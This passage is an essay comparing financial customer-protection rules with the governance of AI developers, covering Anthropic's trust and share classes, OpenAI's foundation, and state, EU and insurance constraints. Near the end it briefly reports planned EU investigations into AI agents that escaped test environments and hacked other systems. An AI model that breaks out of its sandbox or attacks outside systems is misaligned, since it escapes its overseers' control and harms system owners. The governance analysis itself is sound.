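A buffer limits the damage from a loss. Another approach is to keep a firm from risking certain assets at all. FTX claimed to do this in its terms of service, which stated that customers kept ownership of their coins, but the group lent the coins to its sister firm Alameda. The law required this protection at two subsidiaries, FTX Japan and LedgerX, and their customers' assets were still there when the group collapsed.

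Japan's rules came from experience. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins and went bankrupt in 2014, and thieves took about $530 million from another exchange, Coincheck, in 2018. By 2020, Japanese law required crypto exchanges to:

- keep customers' money in a trust
- keep customers' coins apart from their own, with at least 95% in storage that is not connected to the internet
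- hold coins of their own to match whatever customer coins remained online
- have an outside accountant check the separation every year

On November 10, 2022, the day before the FTX group filed for bankruptcy, Japan's financial regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan was included in the filing, but its lawyers confirmed that its customers' assets did not belong to the group's creditors. Customers could withdraw them again from February 21, 2023.

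Customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments, which were in cash and based on November 2022 prices, plus interest. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX Japan got it back, but a customer with one bitcoin at the main exchange had a claim of about $16,900. A bitcoin cost more than $90,000 by the time the payments began.

LedgerX, a small American exchange for crypto derivatives, was regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It had to keep customers' property separate and report on it to the CFTC, and customers had to post in advance the full amount they could lose on a trade. LedgerX stayed solvent, kept operating and was not part of FTX's bankruptcy. Rostin Behnam, who chaired the CFTC, told the Senate in December 2022 that LedgerX customers' property was secure. The FTX estate sold the company in 2023 for about $50 million.

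| | Main FTX exchange | FTX Japan | LedgerX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the rule on customer assets | The company's own terms of service | Japanese law | US law and CFTC rules |
| Who checked | Nobody outside who could see the whole group | An accountant and the regulator | The regulator |
| Customers' assets in November 2022 | About $8 billion missing, according to prosecutors | Intact | Intact |

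The comparison is persuasive because all three companies had the same owner, who was willing to misuse customers' money wherever he could. But it covers only two subsidiaries. FTX bought both as working, regulated companies, LedgerX in 2021 and the Japanese business in 2022, so they came with their own staff and habits. FTX also wanted the CFTC's permission to expand LedgerX, which gave it a good reason to behave well there.

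The protection also covered only the two subsidiaries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that, months before the collapse, LedgerX employees had discovered the code that let Alameda run up debts at the main exchange. The employee who led them raised the matter and later lost her job. Japan's success also depended partly on luck, because the regulator could keep FTX Japan's assets in the country only because the exchange was licensed to sell derivatives. The regulator had no such power over exchanges that dealt only in coins, a gap Japan's parliament moved to close in 2025.

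Separation rules can fail because a firm may still be able to use customers' money illegally. MF Global, an American futures broker with the same regulator as LedgerX, was legally required to keep customers' money separate from its own. In its last days in October 2011, it used that money to meet its own obligations, leaving a shortfall of about $1.6 billion. Customers eventually got everything back, but some waited more than two years.

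### Who pays, who can waive the rule and who can check

The arrangements with the best record share three features. First, the people who make the decision, or who can replace those who make it, bear more of the loss. Second, the firm cannot waive the rule when following it becomes expensive. Third, an outsider can verify whether the firm has complied. The table shows how far each arrangement has these features.

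| Arrangement | Who bears more of the loss | Who can waive the rule | What an outsider can verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double liability | Shareholders, including managers who own shares | Legislators | The shortfall, after the bank fails |
| Insulated managers | Nobody new, though managers may lose their jobs | Usually the board and shareholders together | The charter and bylaws, but not the managers' caution |
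| Spanish provisions | Shareholders, through lower profits in good years | The Bank of Spain | The size of the fund, but less easily the quality of the loans |
| Separate customer assets | The firm's owners and lenders instead of its customers | Legislators and regulators | Whether the assets are there, at any time |

Of the three arrangements, insulation has the least evidence behind it, and that evidence is also the weakest. Insulation removes one source of pressure to take risks but doesn't give anyone a reason to be careful.

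The second feature separates these arrangements from Lehman's risk limit, which Lehman could raise. But a regulated firm can often change some of its rules and not others, and the ones it can change may be the ones that matter. Silicon Valley Bank, the California bank that failed in March 2023, had put too much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's own review that April, the bank broke its internal limits on this risk. In 2022, it kept the bonds and changed the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller. When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it but had not forced it to fix the problem.

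A firm can still influence outsiders who hold the power to waive the rules it must follow. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to spare banks of its size from the strictest rules adopted after 2008. In 2018, after years without a major bank failure, Congress raised the main size threshold for those rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bank had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed.

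The third feature decides whether the other two work in practice. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the futures broker Peregrine Financial, stole more than $200 million from customers over almost twenty years. The law required him to keep their money separate, and the industry's regulator checked, but it mailed its inquiries to an address he had passed off as the bank's, and he forged the replies. The fraud ended in July 2012, when the regulator switched to getting the balances from the bank electronically.

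An inspector can easily verify a bank balance by asking the right person, but the quality of a loan is much harder to judge. In 1928, limited-liability banks looked as safe on paper as neighboring banks. Double liability avoided this problem because nobody had to judge the loans in advance. It required only a receiver who could count the shortfall after a bank failed and shareholders who could still pay.

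## Whether AI developers' governance can withstand investor pressure

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a body that is supposed to put the public ahead of profit can choose most or all of the company's directors. Neither company makes its shareholders pay extra after an accident, as double liability did when banks failed. Whether the body can resist investors depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them and who can change its rules. It also matters whether the body has ever used its power, because an untested power is easy to overestimate.

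### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Most listed companies have one or two classes of shares. Anthropic set out five in its October 2026 filing, mainly to separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
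| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other three seats, so public shareholders cannot elect any directors.

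Selling more shares does not dilute the founders' majority, but they can lose it in other ways. Their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders whenever a majority of the founders cannot agree, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for shareholders to replace them quickly (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*).

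The trust has four of the board's seven seats, but it would lose its majority without one seat that needs extra approval. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or refuse to let the trust remove that director without cause, and pass the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. She can therefore help send the trust's choice of director to a vote of her own staff.

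The trust's majority has also lapsed in practice. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the start of the majority to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. One of the trust's other directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but left it empty for about five months while Anthropic prepared its share sale.

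### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic said in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act.

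It is unclear whether a decision about a dangerous release would reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on such a decision. Anthropic's safety policy offers little protection, because the 2025 version allowed the board to change it after consulting the trust, without the trust's consent.

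The company picked the first trustees in 2023. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors and served renewable one-year terms. In late October 2026, the five-seat trust had four members: the global health executive Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was among the first trustees but now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

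The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it dismissing one or forcing Anthropic to change course.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required supermajority grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful, and that long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the trust's terms. Neither account gave a percentage.

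AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI developers, argued that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing what percentage of shares it requires, particularly since Amazon and Google might own enough to reach it. Trustees may never use their powers if they expect to lose them for annoying investors. In June 2026, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried described the same arrangement as a kill switch that a supermajority of investors could use to end the trust and remove its directors (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

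The listing probably changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can do so, and the new share classes support his reading, at least for the founders. If abolishing the trust takes 75% of the general vote, public shareholders could not do it alone with their 49.9%, while the founders would need about half of the public's votes. Amazon and Google would have no say because their shares carry no votes. But if the rule counts ownership instead of votes, their combined 28% would be enough to block a change, and investors would matter much more than founders.

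loops found no provision for overriding the trust in Anthropic's public pre-listing charter. The only related clause allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent. The failsafe for overriding the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement. As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a voting agreement that may restrict whom the trust appoints. loops thought the company might release both during the listing.

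I find it hard to see a good reason to keep the percentage secret. It contains no trade secrets, and it largely determines whether the trust can check investors.

Investors can also apply pressure without votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the listing. If Anthropic delayed a model, it could miss a target and lose funding. However, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could do without the $10 billion. Zinner also found no sign that a supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure the company.

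### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

Until 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within four days he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and no investor could outvote them. They lost because nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

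The investment boom made this threat believable. In a slump, hundreds of researchers could not have counted on another company to hire them all within a week. An oversight body that can dismiss the chief executive therefore has less power when investors are eager to fund a replacement company. Anthropic's trustees face the same problem, however well their legal documents are written.

The episode was an unclear test of whether a board can put safety before profit. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. A board with clearer evidence of danger and a better explanation for its staff might have won.

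### The attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

Investors then pushed for a new structure. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion funding round of March 2025, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had authority over the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. Investors got ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the company and the right to appoint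 and remove every director.

The attorneys general attached conditions:

- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that outside authority can protect a developer's governance from investors. Billions of dollars in investment depended on the restructuring, but OpenAI still had to leave control with the nonprofit.

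The OpenAI foundation may not use its control over the company. Fried told Gioino that the new directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." Altman picked the current board, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation itself has a lot to gain from growth, since its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, while Anthropic's trustees have no such conflict of interest.

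OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to loosen its conditions. If the structure puts investors off, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI do this before it lists its shares. The attorneys general could refuse, but both are elected, and a successor may decide differently.

For ordinary releases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. Nothing public indicates that the foundation's committee has ever ordered a halt. Executives announced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so even that case shows restraint by the company rather than intervention by the committee.

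### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable guardians. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google had ended those talks by 2021. DeepMind's head can object to a release, but his employer can overrule or replace him.

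xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. If Musk wanted to hold back a model, shareholders could hardly stop him, and if he wanted to release one, neither could anyone else inside the company.

Both parent companies have other large businesses, so neither depends on the next model for survival. This weakens the financial pressure to hurry, but it also means a bad accident would threaten a smaller part of each company.

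### Guardians who backfire

Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper that Gioino describes. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months.

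The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream there permanently, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors cannot remove may hurt both the investors and their own cause. They see the same result at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and many safety researchers later left.

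Fried wants an arrangement that investors can live with for decades, and he considers Anthropic's structure better because its investors can override its guardians. He expects the guardians to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans. AI Lab Watch treats the same feature as a flaw because it wants a structure that will stop something profitable. If the guardians do back off, they can prevent only recklessness that investors also dislike.

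The evidence for either view is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such guardians. Some of Unilever's loss had other causes, including a failed bid for another company's consumer health business in January 2022. But in both cases that ended badly, the guardians had strong legal rights and still lost to people they depended on. OpenAI's directors depended on the staff, and Ben & Jerry's directors depended on Unilever.

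Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that inventive governance structures can do much against the profit motive, as he argued after Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's filing on the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). One subject was what would keep a safety commitment in place when it clearly conflicts with profit.

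Tallarita's earlier research helps answer that. With Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, he studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws allowed directors to consider employees, customers and local communities. That permission evidently did not lead directors to protect these groups. They negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but hardly any protection for the others.

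The directors of a public benefit corporation have a stronger duty because they must weigh its public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so. A person harmed by an AI model cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting that purpose.

### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Anthropic justified its Class F share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted by KSL). The strongest argument for the share is that when Anthropic announced, eleven days after the listing, that it had delayed pretraining its next model, no investor could respond by campaigning for new directors. At an ordinary company, a hedge fund might have bought a few percent of the shares and demanded a faster schedule. The research on American banks whose shareholders could not quickly replace managers also gives this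 argument some support, though it did not establish cause and effect.

The founders are also wealthy enough to be patient. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, and each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Even if a long pause halved the share price, a founder who kept that promise would still have about $2 billion.

Shareholders are only one source of pressure. Developers would still face competition from rivals even if shareholders applied no pressure at all. In February 2026, before Anthropic had any public investors, its leaders dropped the commitment to pause. The founders also signed the computing contracts and believe in the growth that is supposed to pay for them, so protecting them from shareholders does not temper their own optimism.

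It also removes a possible check, since shareholders can sometimes dismiss a chief executive who hides problems or takes absurd risks. Nobody could do that at FTX until it went bankrupt. At Anthropic, only directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, and they would need a working majority on the board. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, even that check depends on the staff.

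On balance, I think founder control makes Anthropic safer as long as its founders are more cautious than its investors. That seems likely today, but no rule guarantees it, and an outsider would have trouble noticing if that changed.

### Applying the three tests

The financial arrangements that worked made decision-makers bear more of the loss, prevented the firm from waiving the rule, and let an outsider check compliance. AI developers do poorly on all three.

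| Developer | Who bears more of the loss | Who can waive the safety rules | What an outsider can verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Nobody new. The trustees have no stake, and the founders own ordinary shares | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace | The share classes and published reports, but not the unpublished agreements |
| OpenAI | Nobody new. The foundation loses money if the company's value falls | Executives and the board, though the foundation's committee can halt a release | The conditions set by the attorneys general, but little of what the committee does |
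| Google DeepMind | Nobody new | Alphabet's management | What Alphabet chooses or has to publish |
| xAI | Nobody new | Musk and SpaceX's management | What SpaceX chooses or has to publish |

OpenAI does slightly better on the second test, because it cannot abolish the committee's veto without the attorneys general noticing. Anthropic does better at keeping its overseers free of financial interest, although this also means they lose nothing if the company is reckless.

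The companies publish accounts of their own conduct. For example, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with a commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the progress "on faith." But because the company wrote the report about itself, readers still have to take much of it on faith.

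### State laws

Some rules come from outside the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 would have made it illegal to release a major model weeks before publishing its safety report, as Google and xAI did in 2025. It also makes a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding for as long as they stand. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause after the law took effect.

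New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state legislature first passed a stronger version that would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before signing.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $67 billion, about what Anthropic would have at its third-quarter pace, and a new model will add 10% to that. Two more weeks of testing would postpone about $260 million in sales, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably deter it more.

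Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could catch a developer that claims to run tests it has skipped. But an annual audit may come months after a risky release, and it mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will also have a reason not to upset them, as rating agencies did before 2008.

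### European enforcement

The European Union has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

For the developer in the example, 3% is about $2 billion. If skipping the two weeks of testing broke the law, the company would lose money on average whenever the chance of the maximum fine exceeded about 13%. Losing access to European customers could cost it much more.

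The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. The investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so would not cover such tests. If they are right, the EU can keep a dangerous model off the European market but cannot stop a company from training it in the United States or using it internally.

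### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside a developer could see test results before a release and notice when managers shorten the tests. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company commits to accepting such evaluators even if other developers don't, but treats most other ways of slowing down as steps the whole industry must take together.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies would help most with the third test. METR had to review Anthropic's risk report after the company wrote it, whereas an evaluator inside the company could ask for the underlying data at once. But a developer that invites evaluators can also limit what they see or send them home. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not send them away.

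An evaluator with access to an AI developer also needs the power to block a release, or a quick route to someone who has it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to the bank, but this did not prevent its failure.

### Compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that developers carry liability insurance for the harm their models might do. Developers would then pay in advance for the risks they impose on outsiders. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak.

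Suppose two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% but cost the developer $190 million in postponed sales. If the developer's insurance covers the whole loss, the testing lowers a fair premium by $500 million, so the developer should wait. If it covers only $16 billion, the premium falls by $80 million, and the developer saves money by releasing immediately.

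The $16 billion is roughly what the American nuclear industry's compulsory scheme can pay after a single accident. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all plant owners share any cost above that, up to the limit. AI developers could share losses in the same way, which would give each a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But even a scheme as large as the nuclear one would be too small to change the decision in this example.

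Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, since no frontier model has caused a disaster and the lack of past disasters is little guide to the odds of a rare one. They could set premiums too low, especially in a boom, when they compete for customers much as mortgage lenders did. A legal minimum for premiums or safeguards would limit that problem.

| Constraint | Could stop | Would not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
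| California's SB 53 | A developer ignoring its published framework, or releasing a model without a report | A developer weakening the framework openly |
| New York's RAISE Act | A developer keeping a serious incident quiet for weeks | A risky release that the framework allows |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | False claims about following the rules | A risky release between audits |
| EU powers | Sales of a dangerous model in Europe | Training elsewhere, and perhaps internal use |
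| Embedded evaluators | Hidden cuts to testing | A release, unless they or a regulator can block it |
| Compulsory insurance | A release that earns less than it adds to the premium | A profitable release whose worst harm exceeds the coverage |

Most of these constraints apply when a developer releases a model or reports on one, and few apply during training or internal use, when several of the incidents of 2026 happened.
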